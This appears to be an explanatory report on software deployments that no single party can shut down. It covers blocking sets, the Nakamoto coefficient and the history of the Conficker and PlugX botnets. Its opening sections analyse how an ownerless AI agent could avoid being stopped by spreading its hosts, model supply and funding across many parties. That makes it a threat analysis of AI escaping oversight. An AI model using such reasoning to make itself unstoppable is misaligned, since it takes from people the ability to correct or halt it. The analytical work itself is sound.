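# Decentralized software deployments that no single party can shut down

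## What it takes to shut software down

A decentralized software deployment is a program, or a set of cooperating programs, that runs on machines belonging to many separate parties. Unlike most software, some of these deployments have no owner who can shut them down, so an authority that orders a shutdown may find nobody able to carry it out. Known cases include file-sharing networks, programs on blockchains, and networks of infected computers whose makers abandoned them long ago. More recently, developers have begun to build AI agents (programs in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions with tools) that are meant to run without such an owner.

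In this report, *single-party shutdown* means that one person, company or authority can stop a whole system without anyone else's consent. An *off-switch* is any technical or legal means an identifiable party can use to stop a system.

### An ordinary web service

Suppose a small company runs its booking website on a machine rented from a cloud provider. Customers reach the site through a domain name, and the company pays the monthly bill by bank card. The company can delete the program, the cloud provider can switch off the machine, and a court can order either of them to act. Everyone with the power to shut the site down can be identified and located. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, February 2026), a paper on AI agents that run on decentralized infrastructure, treats this kind of control as the normal state of computing: providers terminate virtual machines, platforms suspend accounts,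 and regulators compel companies to change or close a service.

Running software on more machines does not prevent one party from shutting it down if that party controls them all. A firm may run a program on thousands of servers across several continents, yet its administrators can stop them all with one instruction. In *Defining Decentralization*, Szeląg, Abadi and Naseri (2026) separate *distribution*, which concerns where the parts of a system are, from *decentralization*, which concerns how many centers those parts depend on. They argue that a claim of decentralization means little until its author specifies which part of the system it covers and what kind of center counts, such as ownership or authority. Their running example is federated learning, which people often describe as decentralized. In this way of training an AI model, many devices each learn from their own data and send updates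 to a central server. The data are spread out, but every device depends on that server.

### Four things a running system needs

A program keeps running only while it has four things: copies of its code on working machines, a channel for instructions or updates, someone who pays, and access to the outside services it relies on. The booking site gets each of these from one party or very few. The systems in the following sections spread at least one of them across many parties.

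*Copies on working machines.* A *botnet* is a set of computers infected with the same malware, which lets an operator control them, so copies of the malware sit on strangers' machines. In a *peer-to-peer network*, the participants serve each other without a central server. A *blockchain* is a shared record of transactions that many computers store and extend under common rules, and a *validator* is a computer operator who helps decide which transactions the blockchain accepts. A *smart contract* is a program that is stored on a blockchain and that all its validators run. Nobody, including its author, can change or end a smart contract after its release unless its code allows it.

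One way to shut software down is through the channel that delivers its instructions or updates. A botnet's operator sends instructions through a channel called *command and control*. Defenders can sometimes redirect it to a *sinkhole*, a server of their own that receives the infected machines' connections instead. Legitimate systems also need updates, and these can come from surprisingly few sources. *SoK* (Ovezik, Karakostas and Kiayias, 2022) reports that 99.15 percent of Bitcoin's full nodes, the computers that store and check its whole ledger, ran a single program, Bitcoin Core.

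To keep running, software needs someone to pay for its electricity and hosting. The owners of infected computers pay for a botnet without knowing it. On a blockchain, users pay fees and validators collect rewards. An AI agent without an owner needs its own funds or supporters who keep adding money to its account.

*Outside services.* A smart contract runs on the validators' machines, but its users mostly reach it through an *RPC provider*, a company whose servers let software read from and write to a blockchain. They do this because storing the full ledger takes a lot of space. In August 2022, according to Ovezik and colleagues, Bitcoin's took up 485 gigabytes and Ethereum's 819. A wallet program that relies entirely on somebody else's node must trust the data it receives, and the node's operator can block its transactions or show it false ones. For AI agents, the most important outside service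 is usually the model. A *model API* gives access to a model that runs on its provider's computers, and the provider can withdraw that access. With *open weights*, the developer publishes the model's trained parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run a copy.

A *chokepoint* is a service that the system needs, that has no ready substitute and that few parties control. A system can have a chokepoint even when its other parts are thoroughly decentralized, because decentralizing one requirement doesn't decentralize the rest. For example, dollar-backed stablecoins, tokens that a company promises to redeem for a dollar each, move on a blockchain with many validators, but one company issues and redeems them. Ovezik and colleagues divide a blockchain system into eight layers, from hardware up to governance and geography. They propose a "Minimum Decentralization Test", which a system fails if,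 in any layer, a single legal person controls enough to break one of the properties its users count on. Stablecoins fail at the governance layer. A similar problem can occur at the hardware layer, where independent validators may all rent from the same cloud provider, which controls their access to the network.

### Counting the parties who could stop it

These observations suggest a test for blockchains, botnets and AI agents, which is to count the smallest number of independent parties whose refusal would stop the system. If the number is one, a single party can shut the system down, and if it is three, those three must act together. If it is several thousand, no realistic coalition will form, and anyone who wants the system gone must find another way.

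The closest formal analogue comes from research on payment networks such as Stellar, in which each participant chooses whose agreement it requires. *The Sum of Its Parts* (Florian, Henningsen and colleagues, 2020) defines quorums as the groups of participants that can reach a decision by themselves. A *blocking set* is any set of participants that has at least one member in every quorum. Without its cooperation, no quorum can form and the network halts. *Crawling the MobileCoin Quorum System* (2021), an analysis of another payment network, notes that the members of such a set may "crash or become uncooperative", with the same result. A blocking set is *minimal* if dropping any member would leave some quorum intact, and the test measures the size of the smallest one.

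Florian and colleagues illustrate this with five participants, numbered 0 to 4, and two minimal quorums, {0, 1, 2} and {0, 3, 4}. Participants 1 and 3 could halt the network together, since each quorum contains one of them. So could 1 and 4, 2 and 3, or 2 and 4. But participant 0 belongs to both quorums and can halt the network alone, so the test gives a result of one even though there are five participants.

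The same reasoning applies to an AI agent. Suppose its program can run on any of three rented hosts, A, B and C, and moves to another if one refuses. It makes decisions by calling the model API of a single supplier, M, and its software works with no other model. It has enough money for a year. The combinations that keep it running are {A, M}, {B, M} and {C, M}. M is in all of them, so M's refusal alone would stop the agent, and the smallest number of parties that can shut it down is one. The only other minimal blocking set is {A, B, C}. Adding ten more hosts would leave the number at one, while adding a second, interchangeable model supplier would raise it to two. If the hosts could run an open-weight model themselves, M would no longer be needed and the number would be three.

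In simple cases like this, where each requirement has its own list of interchangeable suppliers, the answer is the length of the shortest list:

$$N = \min_i n_i$$

where $n_i$ is the number of independent suppliers of requirement $i$.

The main difficulty is deciding which parties are independent. If hosts A, B and C all resell machines from one data-center company, that company can stop all three. If all three fall under one court, a single order may reach them, so they count as one party for that court's purposes. The answer can also change over time. If the agent's money runs out after a year and only one sympathizer is willing to refill the account, that person can end the system by doing nothing. But if a supplier refuses service and somebody connects a replacement within an hour, the supplier has not really stopped the system.

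### The Nakamoto coefficient

Blockchain researchers use a similar count, named after Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. Srinivasan and Lee, in *Quantifying Decentralization* (2017), proposed listing the essential subsystems of a blockchain, finding for each the smallest number of entities that together hold 51 percent of it, and taking the lowest of those numbers. The threshold is slightly off. As *SoK* (2025), a later survey under the same label, points out, any share above one half is a majority. With the parties sorted from largest to smallest and $s_i$ as the share of party $i$, the coefficient of a subsystem is

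$$NC = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i > 0.5\Big\}$$

Srinivasan and Lee looked at six subsystems: mining (the competition to add blocks), client software, developers, exchanges, the location of nodes, and the ownership of coins. Bitcoin and Ethereum both scored 1 because more than half of each network's nodes ran the same client program. They conceded that the result depends on which subsystems are chosen. If a founder and spokesman is considered essential to Ethereum, for example, it scores 1 for that reason alone.

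A value of 1 that comes from client software is misleading about shutdown. It measures how many entities an attacker would have to *compromise*, and a poisoned update to a dominant program could do great damage. But if the developers stopped work, the installed copies would keep running. In *Against the Minimum Majority Measure*, a reply to Srinivasan and Lee, Harding similarly objects that some of the six subsystems have little to do with why Bitcoin needs decentralization. He adds that the underlying figures are easy to fake, since miners name themselves and nodes report their own software version. This second objection applies to any count of independent parties, including the one proposed here.

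Trail of Bits, a security firm, defines the coefficient as the minimum number of entities needed to disrupt the system, which is closer to what a shutdown requires. *Decentralization in PoS Blockchain Consensus* (Motepalli and Jacobsen, 2025) quantifies the difference between halting a proof-of-stake blockchain, where each validator's vote is weighted by the tokens it has deposited, and rewriting its record. On the chains studied, a new block needs approval from validators with two thirds of the total weight. Validators with one third can therefore halt the chain by withholding approval, while rewriting its record takes two thirds. On Polygon, which had 105 validators in October 2024, the four largest held enough weight to halt the chain or censor an application, and the twelve largest held enough to rewrite the record. Across the ten chains in the study, between 2.93 and 16 percent of the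 validators were enough to halt the chain.

Four mining pools, groups of miners who let a leader assemble their blocks, controlled more than 75 percent of Bitcoin's computing power when Ovezik and colleagues wrote. If all four switched off, the remaining miners would keep the network running, though slowly until it adjusted the difficulty of mining. The four could do more harm by continuing to mine and rejecting everyone else's blocks. The number of pools needed for a majority is therefore a measure of how many an attacker would have to recruit, but a much weaker guide to how many would have to quit before the network stopped.

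All these numbers depend on what counts as one party. *From Concept to Measurement* (2025) lists the options: a node, a mining pool, a staking provider (a service that deposits tokens on behalf of many customers), a validator operator, an organization, or a beneficial owner. This choice can matter more than any other factor. Motepalli and Jacobsen count over 800,000 validators on Ethereum, where a deposit of 32 ether is enough to create one, but they also report that Lido, a staking provider, controlled about 32.7 percent of them. If each staking provider counts as one party, the number needed for a halt falls to roughly one. They also warn that collusion among validators, which is hard to detect, distorts the count.

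The coefficient often can't be applied outside blockchains. *Are Crypto Ecosystems (De)centralizing?* (2025) notes that it assumes a threshold at which some coalition controls the entire system. A file-sharing network has no such threshold because it has no vote that a majority could win. The smallest-number test requires only a list of what the system needs and who supplies it.

### Infrastructural hardness

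Hu and Rong approach the same question from political theory. They deliberately define "sovereignty" narrowly, as "the practical absence of unilateral override power over a system's continued existence". In this sense, sovereignty implies neither a right to rule nor autonomy. An agent on a commercial cloud may act for weeks without human direction, but it stops as soon as its host shuts it down. A simple, fixed program on a blockchain may be very hard to remove even though it makes no real decisions.

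They treat this sovereignty as a matter of degree and call the scale *infrastructural hardness*: how far the underlying technical systems resist unilateral intervention, termination or collapse. Six properties contribute to it:

- decentralization of execution, meaning the number and geographic spread of the machines that do the computing;
- cryptographic self-custody, meaning that the agent alone controls its keys, credentials and assets;
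- protocol-mediated governance, where a change of parameters requires agreement across the network;
- economic resilience, the availability of resources that do not depend on any single provider;
- code immutability, or whether anyone can modify the program after its release;
- path dependency, the degree to which earlier choices constrain later changes.

The list is a useful set of questions, but Hu and Rong don't weight the properties, so adding them up could mislead. The agent with three hosts and one model supplier might hold its own keys and run code that nobody can alter, but it would still stop as soon as its supplier closed the account. Hu and Rong acknowledge this in general terms, writing that an agent gains protection from every layer beneath it and remains vulnerable to failure at any of them.

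Hu and Rong are less convincing when they argue that validators cannot single out a particular smart contract without breaking protocol rules. That may be true of one validator acting alone, but Florian and colleagues show that a blocking set can refuse only the transactions it chooses, and on Polygon four validators would have been enough. Elsewhere in the paper, Hu and Rong do allow for this kind of pressure, naming coordinated action and an agent's economic dependencies as means of control that remain when no single party can shut it down.

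### Four outcomes that look alike

Reports that a decentralized system has been "taken down" can refer to different events. A system has *stopped* when no working copy is left, or when the remaining copies can no longer do their job. It is *disconnected from its operator* when copies still run but the operator's instructions no longer reach them. A sinkhole does this to malware, which stays on the infected machines and may keep doing whatever it does without orders. A system is *blocked for most users* when the usual websites and RPC providers refuse to serve it, but the program still runs and anyone with the skill to reach it directly can use it. It is *abandoned* when the people who ran it, paid for it or used it have gradually left without being forced out.

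The smallest-number test has to be run separately for each outcome because the answers can differ. If a botnet takes its orders through one domain name, the company that administers the name can act alone to disconnect the operator, but stopping the botnet means cleaning every infected machine. A handful of companies may be able to shut most of the public out of a smart contract. Halting the contract on a chain like Polygon takes validators with a third of the weight, and they would have to either halt every other program on the chain too or agree to censor this one.

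People can abandon a system without forming a coalition, and the effect depends on why the system was running. Some systems last because people choose to run them (persistence by participation), and they fade when those people lose interest. Others last because nobody notices them or bothers to remove them (persistence by neglect), so an operator's departure may change very little.

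## Conficker: a botnet that outlived its operators

Conficker is a worm, a kind of malware that copies itself between computers. It appeared in November 2008, infected millions of Windows computers and linked them into one of the largest botnets on record. Its operators released their last known update in April 2009, but the infected machines kept trying to contact them for years. Defenders logged those attempts, and those records are unusually good evidence of how long software can last after its operators leave.

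### The outbreak

On 23 October 2008, Microsoft issued an emergency patch for a flaw in Windows that let an attacker run programs on a computer over a network without logging in. About four weeks later, Conficker began searching for computers that lacked the patch. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned, reproduces measurements by the research institute SRI International. For most of 20 November, about 3,000 infected computers an hour were probing the addresses that SRI monitored for attacks, only slightly above the normal level. By nine the next morning, the figure was 115,000 an hour.

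Qualys, a security firm, estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. By then the operators had released a second version, Conficker B, which could spread even to patched computers through USB drives and shared folders with weak passwords. The worm was hard to remove because it switched off Windows updates and common antivirus programs and blocked access to security companies' websites.

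### The contest over domain names

Conficker used *domain generation* to avoid depending on a single domain name, which one company could have withdrawn. Every day, all infected computers used the same formula to generate that day's list of 250 random-looking domain names, then tried to contact them. The operators, who also had the formula, needed to register only one of those names to deliver an update, but anyone trying to keep them out had to block the whole list each day.

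Researchers worked out the formula and could then calculate future lists of domain names. According to *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), the firm Support Intelligence was soon registering 500 of the names a day at its own expense. A similar effort against the spam botnet Srizbi had recently failed. The security firm FireEye had registered that botnet's names for about two weeks but couldn't afford to continue, and the operators regained control.

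In late January 2009 Support Intelligence asked for help from ICANN, which coordinates the domain-name system. A few days later researchers, Microsoft, the FBI and several domain registries (the operators of endings such as .com) met in Atlanta and formed what became the Conficker Working Group. ICANN agreed to waive its fees, and the registries blocked the names or pointed them at sinkholes.

Version A used domain names with five endings (.com, .net, .org, .info and .biz) run by three companies, so the smallest number of parties that could disconnect the operators was three. All three had to act, because the operators could have reached the infected computers through any registry that kept selling the names. Version B added .cn, .ws and .cc, so the group also needed China's registry, which agreed faster than the group's members had expected.

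The group had two known slips, on 10 and 17 March 2009, when it missed domain names it should have registered. The operators used those names to move more machines to a new version, Conficker C, which nearly a million computers received in all. The Rendon Group attributes the slips mainly to human error. Its document gives the number of missed names as two in the narrative but three in a later passage.

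Conficker C was a direct response to the blocking. From 1 April it generated 50,000 names a day under about 110 endings, most of them national. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000, so a single name the defenders missed would have reached about one machine in a hundred that day. But about a hundred registries now had to cooperate, up from a handful, and ICANN had less than three weeks to find and persuade them. Some refused to block anything without a court order. Piscitello concludes that blocking at the registries does not scale, because the attacker can lengthen the list far more easily than the defenders can block every name on it.

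Despite worldwide press coverage, nothing happened on 1 April. About a week later, the operators sent an update through version C's peer-to-peer network, which no registry controlled. Kaspersky Lab, an antivirus company, counted 200,652 addresses in this network over 24 hours (eWeek, *conficker infection analysis turns spotlight on number of compromises*), while millions of machines were infected in total.

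The update installed one program that sent spam and another that sold fake antivirus software. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), a study of the botnet's decline, reports that close to a million people bought the fake software, for $50 to $100 each. In 2011, police in several countries arrested people connected with the fraud. The update removed most of itself on 3 May 2009, and the operators released no further version.

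### Disconnected but still infected

When an infected machine contacted a blocked name, it reached a sinkhole, which recorded the machine's address and the time and sent nothing back. The sinkhole's owners could not have told the worm to delete itself, because Conficker accepted an update only if it carried a valid digital signature, and making one required a private key that presumably only the author held. This kept rival criminals from stealing the botnet and defenders from dismantling it. Rodney Joffe of the registry company Neustar, who later led the working group, complained in 2009 that laws against running programs on other people's computers without permission also prevented the release of countermeasures.

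The worm didn't need orders to spread, either. In May 2009 the security company Symantec estimated that the worm was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time. Patrick Runald, who had worked on several cleanups, explains in Infosecurity Magazine's *Thoughts from a security researcher on Conficker* that staff would patch an office computer, and then an infected USB drive or shared folder would infect it again. The best remedy was to turn the whole network off and clean the machines one at a time.

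The Rendon Group interviewed 15 members of the working group. Nearly all of them considered it a success that the author had lost control of the botnet. They considered the failure to clean up infected computers their biggest, and those who mentioned it used phrases such as "absolute failure" and "barely even touched", although some thought that cleaning up millions of strangers' computers had never been realistic. Members also discussed an endgame as early as February 2009 without agreeing on when to stop, and some national registries later gave up blocking version C's domain names.

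The claim of success needs some qualification because it comes from the people who did the work. Several of them admitted that a determined author would eventually have found a gap in the blocking, and the peer-to-peer update had already bypassed it. The report says the author "did not seem to have tried his or her hardest", perhaps partly because of the publicity and Microsoft's $250,000 reward. The registries made the botnet much harder to use, but its operators also seem to have abandoned it.

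### Six years of sinkhole logs

Because the operators were gone and patches had long been available, changes in the number of infected machines mostly reflected cleanup. This gave Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten a rare chance to measure how fast owners remove malware. They obtained the sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 and analyzed 62 countries, including the members of the OECD and the European Union and others with many infections.

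The logs record internet addresses, which don't correspond one-to-one with computers. Many internet providers change their customers' addresses regularly. In Germany a customer typically got a new one every 24 hours, so one infected computer could appear seven times in a week's log, while a Dutch customer could keep the same address for months. Computers that share an address, as they do in most offices, can be counted as one. Whole internet providers in India used shared addresses, so Asghari and colleagues left the country out. They also left out Malaysia, where the counts fell and fluctuated for months at a time, probably because of filtering.

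For the remaining countries, they used the average number of different addresses per hour, since few machines change address within an hour. This misses every computer that is switched off or doesn't contact a sinkhole in that hour, but the undercount doesn't matter much when measuring a rate of decline. They then divided these averages by each country's number of broadband subscribers and removed the sudden dips from when a sinkhole was out of service.

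The resulting curves had a similar shape everywhere, with rapid growth, a plateau and a long decline. The study describes them with a model in two parts:

$$
\text{bots}(t) =
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{K}{1+e^{-r(t-t_0)}} & \text{if } t < t_P \\[2ex]
H\,e^{-\gamma (t-t_P)} & \text{if } t \ge t_P
\end{cases}
$$

The upper line is logistic growth. The number of infected machines (bots) rises at a rate set by $r$ and reaches half of its ceiling $K$ at time $t_0$. Growth slows as the worm runs out of vulnerable computers, and the number of bots peaks at $H$ at time $t_P$. The lower line is exponential decay at rate $\gamma$, in which the botnet loses the same fraction of its remaining machines every week.

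Asghari and colleagues also tried standard epidemic models but rejected them. The basic version assumes no reinfection, which was false for Conficker, and for some countries quite different parameter values fitted the data equally well. The two-part model does not explain causes, but it fitted every country's data closely, with $R^2$ values between 0.95 and 1.

Infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, about two years after the patch. The median decay rate was 0.009 a week, so the botnet shrank by 37 percent a year. It shrank by about 23 percent a year in the slowest countries and by more than 50 percent in the fastest.

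### Why cleanup was slow

Several governments and industry groups had set up national centers to speed up cleanup. The centers collected data on infected machines, passed it to internet providers and offered customers help with removal. Countries with a center did not clean up measurably faster than the others. A rank test of the difference in decay rates gave a p-value of 0.54, so a difference at least that large would appear about half the time even if the centers had no effect. However, the OECD had listed only six countries with active centers in late 2011, and a comparison with so few countries in one group could easily miss a modest benefit.

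In most of these countries, the large majority of infected machines were on the networks of consumer internet providers, which the centers covered, so gaps in coverage don't excuse the centers' results. Participants in the German and Dutch programs said they had passed the Conficker data on to providers, so Asghari and colleagues suspect that the providers ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. Jisc (2014), which serves British universities, similarly switched off its own Conficker monitoring because the system was producing only a handful of alerts a day and no longer seemed worth the effort. Contacting customers didn't always work either. Two North American providers told Asghari and colleagues that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were infected again soon after a cleanup.

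A country's rate of unlicensed software and its level of information and communications technology (ICT) development predicted how bad its infection became. The study compared peak infections per user of Windows XP or Vista, the main vulnerable systems. With other factors equal, countries with high rates of unlicensed software (one standard deviation above the mean) had peaks 5.5 times as high as countries with low rates (one standard deviation below). Countries that scored low on an index of ICT infrastructure, use and skills had peaks 2.2 times as high as those that scored high. Together the two factors accounted for 78 percent of the variation. Unlicensed software plausibly raised the peaks because people with pirated copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear that an update will disable their copy.

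The study explains the height of the peak better than the speed of the decline. Use of XP and Vista fell as people replaced their old computers, but this correlated only weakly (0.26) with Conficker's decline, and in many countries the botnet shrank more slowly than the use of those systems. The owners of infected machines were therefore less likely than the average user to upgrade. Some of the machines may have had nobody looking after them, and the study suggests that these could include forgotten embedded systems (computers built into other equipment).

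Leaving a disconnected worm in place wasn't harmless. Over six weeks in late 2014, about 15 percent of the IP addresses infected with Gameover Zeus, a newer botnet, also appeared in the Conficker logs. Machines change addresses, which distorts that figure, but a day-by-day comparison still showed a 6 percent overlap.

### A million machines, projected to 2026

The time in which the botnet halves follows from the decay rate:

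$$t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{\gamma} = \frac{0.693}{0.009} \approx 77 \text{ weeks}$$

Nearly a million machines were still infected when the study's data ended. Twelve years, or about 626 weeks, separate that point from the autumn of 2026. At the median rate a million machines would have shrunk to

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times e^{-0.009 \times 626} \approx 3{,}600$$

The result is very sensitive to the rate. The table shows the same calculation for the slow and fast ends of the range, starting from a million machines at the beginning of October 2014.

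| Date | Slow (23% a year) | Median (37% a year) | Fast (50% a year) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| May 2017 | 500,000 | 290,000 | 160,000 |
| Mid-2019 | 290,000 | 110,000 | 37,000 |
| October 2026 | 44,000 | 3,600 | 240 |

Later counts were higher than the median projection. Nearly seven years after the outbreak, sinkholes routinely recorded over 700,000 infected addresses, according to DomainTools' *Farsight TXT Record*. In May 2017, Joffe put the figure at around 600,000 in PC Authority's *Forgotten Conficker worm resurfaces to infect systems with WannaCry* and said it had stayed "pretty constant" for at least five years. The most recent public estimate appears to be about 500,000 infections, which The New York Times gave for 2019 and Ilta-Sanomat's Finnish article *Kaaos iski yllättäen* repeated in 2021. No sinkhole count seems to have been published for the years since, so the projection for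 2026 remains untested.

Part of the gap may come from counting addresses instead of machines. In 2011 SecurityWeek equated four million addresses a day with about two million computers. If the same ratio held in 2017, Joffe's 600,000 addresses would represent 300,000 machines, almost exactly the median projection. Halving the figure reported for 2019, however, would still leave it at more than twice the projection.

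Joffe's account of the trend is harder to reconcile with the study. He described hardly any change, but a botnet that shrinks by 37 percent a year loses about 90 percent of its machines in five years. The study is the better guide for the years up to 2014, because it explains how it corrected the logs, while Joffe gave a round number in an interview. Only such round numbers are available after 2014, and they suggest that the decline slowed.

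There are good reasons why the decline might have leveled off. Joffe said that the worm was still infecting new systems as old ones went out of service. The model's decay rate is net of new infections, so the botnet would stop shrinking if they came to match removals. A decline also tends to slow when some machines disappear faster than others, because those left are increasingly the ones nobody cleans. The median also gives each country equal weight and leaves out India, which had some of the heaviest infections. If the plateau was real, Conficker will last as long as there are enough old Windows machines on poorly maintained networks, and a half-life measured before 2014 is a poor guide to when it will end.

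Antivirus companies' detection counts show that Conficker was still spreading nine years after its release, but not how many machines it occupied. A sinkhole contact comes from a machine running the worm, whereas an antivirus detection means that a company's product found the worm on a customer's computer, often during an attempted infection. The number of detections also depends on how many customers the company has. Kaldata's *Conficker*, a Bulgarian report on data from the antivirus company Trend Micro, gives 290,000 detections for 2015, 300,000 for 2016 and 330,000 for 2017 up to the time of writing. CyberScoop's *Conficker worm still spreading despite being nearly 10 years old* reported 2.5 million successful infections for 2017 from the same company's research, but Kaldata gives that number for 2012.

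### Keeping the names out of other hands

Defenders have to keep control of a botnet's domains for as long as infected machines contact them, as the Retadup worm shows. In 2019 French police took over Retadup's control servers and used them to order the worm to delete itself, which cleaned more than 850,000 computers. Copies survived on USB drives and on computers without an internet connection. According to CNews' *Побежденный семь лет назад червь Retadup снова заражает устройства в России* (2026), unknown attackers registered the old control domains again in 2024. When someone plugs in an old infected drive, the worm now contacts one of these domains and downloads newer malware. Kaspersky's products blocked about 15,000 Retadup attacks between January and September 2026.

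A stranger who acquired one of Conficker's domain names would have a harder time controlling the infected machines, because they would reject any update without the right signature. The stranger would still get a list of badly maintained computers, and Joffe believed that criminals had collected such lists in 2017 to find victims for the WannaCry ransomware. Anyone who still has the original signing key could send updates that the machines would accept, using just one domain name that the registries had stopped blocking.

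## PlugX, Gameover Zeus and Mozi: botnets removed from outside

The people fighting Conficker could never order the worm to remove itself because they lacked its author's signing key. Some other botnets that also seemed to have no owner had a weakness that someone could still exploit. Police deleted the PlugX worm from thousands of computers with a command the worm's authors had written. Taking down Gameover Zeus required a coordinated operation across ten countries. A single signed update disabled most of Mozi.

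### A worm that called one address

PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers remotely and copying their files. According to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, front companies for China's Ministry of State Security developed it in 2008. In 2020 a hacking group known as Mustang Panda added the ability to spread through USB drives, which let it reach networks with no internet connection. When someone opens an infected drive, they see a shortcut. Clicking it shows their files as usual but also copies PlugX to the computer, which then infects other drives plugged into it.

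Aimé and Meslay's *Unplugging PlugX* (2024) describes how their employer, the French security firm Sekoia, took over one of the worm's four known control servers. Another firm, Sophos, had published an analysis of the worm in March 2023, and all of its samples contacted the same hardcoded IP address. By September 2023 nothing responded there. Sekoia acquired the address for $7 and set up a sinkhole, which was soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second.

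Sekoia had expected a few thousand victims. Over six months, more than 2.5 million different IP addresses in over 170 countries contacted the sinkhole, with 90,000 to 100,000 on a typical day. Because computers change addresses, the daily figure better indicates the botnet's size, which Aimé and Meslay call small. About 15 countries accounted for more than 80 percent of the infections in a one-day sample, with Nigeria, India and Iran at the top.

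PlugX encrypted its traffic but didn't check commands for a digital signature, so it accepted them from whoever held the address. It also had a built-in command to delete itself. Sekoia could therefore clean an infected computer with a single reply to one of its requests, and the same reply worked on all of them.

This method left infected USB drives untouched, so they could infect the computer again. Aimé and Meslay also wrote a small program that cleaned both the computer and any drive plugged into it. This was more intrusive because it moved the owner's files back to their usual place on the drive and deleted the copies that the worm had set aside to steal. Neither method could reach offline computers or unplugged drives. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way the worm spread made it "nearly unstoppable", even though they controlled its server.

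### Ten countries and nine warrants

Sekoia could have sent the deletion command to every machine that contacted it, but that would have changed software on computers around the world without their owners' permission. Sekoia therefore left the decision to each country's police and cybersecurity authorities. An infected computer may reach the internet through another country, for example over a satellite link, so the authorities had to list the networks they were willing to clean. Sekoia would then give them access to its cleaning system for three months.

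The French operation began on 18 July 2024 with Europol's support. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for the sinkhole's logs and 22 expressed interest in remote disinfection, but only ten carried it out. In those ten, the sinkhole sent 59,475 cleaning commands or programs to 5,539 IP addresses, equal to about 6 percent of the addresses that contacted it in a day. Sekoia wrote in a December 2024 report, quoted by The Hacker News (2024), that the low number was unsurprising because the participating countries weren't the most infected and some had approved only particular networks or addresses.

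Each address received almost 11 cleaning attempts on average. The campaign mainly used the self-delete command, so some attempts may have gone to computers reinfected by an infected drive. Several computers sharing one address would produce the same pattern.

The United States ran its own part of the operation under court warrants. Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41(b)(6)(B) lets a judge authorize remote searches of hacked computers in five or more judicial districts with a single warrant. An FBI agent set out the plan in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*. French police, who already had access to the server, would work with the FBI to request each infected machine's IP address and send the self-delete command only to machines in the United States. The FBI had tested the command and found that it didn't affect legitimate files. The warrant didn't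 allow agents to copy the computers' contents.

A judge issued the first warrant on 28 August 2024, and the ninth and last expired on 3 January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release later that month, *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*, gives a total of about 4,258 "computers and networks".

That is far below the 45,000 American IP addresses that had contacted the server since September 2023. Much of the difference probably comes from computers that changed addresses or that their owners had cleaned or retired before the first warrant. The FBI agent wrote in December 2024 that the rate of disinfection had been consistent and that numerous computers were still infected. The rate should have fallen if the FBI had been cleaning a fixed set of machines. A steady rate suggests that new infections were replacing some of the deleted ones,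 or that many machines contacted the server only occasionally.

### Peer-to-peer botnets

A botnet without a central server has no single address that a company like Sekoia could buy. *SoK: P2PWNED* (2013), by Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, examined how well this protects a botnet. They measured all eleven peer-to-peer botnets they found active in November 2012, which belonged to the Zeus, Sality, ZeroAccess and Kelihos malware families. They left out Conficker because it used its peer-to-peer network only as a backup.

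Each infected machine in such a botnet keeps a *peer list*, a list of the addresses of some other infected machines. Rossow and colleagues counted the machines in two ways. A *crawler* contacts known machines, asks for their peer lists, and repeats this with the machines on those lists. It can't reach computers behind a home router or an office firewall, which block incoming connections. A *sensor* is a fake member of the botnet that gets onto many peer lists and waits for other machines to contact it, so it also detects machines that a crawler can't reach.

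The table shows the IP addresses that each method found in 24 hours. For ZeroAccess, which ran several separate networks, it gives the largest.

| Botnet | Found by crawler | Answered crawler | Contacted sensor |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sality, version 3 | 22,351 | 8,244 | 912,090 |
| Sality, version 4 | 2,113 | 846 | 95,809 |
| Zeus | 63,976 | 8,306 | 193,495 |
| ZeroAccess, version 2 | 350,436 | 88,804 | 443,039 |

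The sensor in Sality version 3 recorded about 110 times as many addresses as answered the crawler. The gap was much smaller for ZeroAccess because its peer lists also included machines that couldn't receive connections. A sensor's address count is still only an approximation of the number of machines. Zeus gave each machine a fixed identifier, and the sensor recorded only about 140,000 identifiers at 193,495 addresses.

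To take over a peer-to-peer botnet, defenders try to replace the entries in its peer lists with the addresses of their own sinkholes. Rossow and colleagues treat the botnet as a graph. $V_r$ is the set of machines that can receive connections, $V_n$ the set of those that can only make them, and $S$ the set of sinkholes. The takeover is complete when two conditions hold for every $v$ in $V_r \cup V_n$:

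$$
\exists\, s \in S : (v,s) \in E_v
\qquad \text{and} \qquad
\big[(v,u) \in E_v,\; u \notin S\big] \Rightarrow u \notin V_r
$$

Here $E_v$ is the peer list of machine $v$. The first condition requires every machine to have at least one sinkhole on its peer list. The second requires any other machines on that list to be unreachable, so that infected machines can no longer pass instructions to each other. Defenders must also prevent the machines from using any backup channel.

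Rossow and colleagues built prototypes of these attacks and tried them on the live botnets without attempting a full takedown. Kelihos was fairly easy to sinkhole. Researchers had already sinkholed its first two versions, in September 2011 and March 2012, but a third then appeared. ZeroAccess was also vulnerable. Sality resisted much better, because its machines rated their neighbors' behavior and did not readily replace those with good ratings. Zeus machines blocked addresses that contacted them too often. A Zeus machine that went a week without an update could also look for new peers through a changing list of domain names. A lasting takeover would therefore require several domain registries to cooperate while defenders attacked the peer lists.

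A botnet's long life was therefore poor evidence of a strong design. ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived families in the study, although its design made it relatively easy to sinkhole. It may have lasted partly because nobody had yet seriously tried to stop it.

All the active botnets in the study used digital signatures, which prevented outsiders from writing new commands for them the way Sekoia later did for PlugX. Storm, a botnet from 2007, had lacked this protection, and researchers showed in 2008 that anyone could run programs on its infected machines. Every botnet in the study was still open to at least one form of attack, because its machines had to cooperate with unknown machines to stay connected and had no central authority to identify the genuine ones.

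### Gameover Zeus

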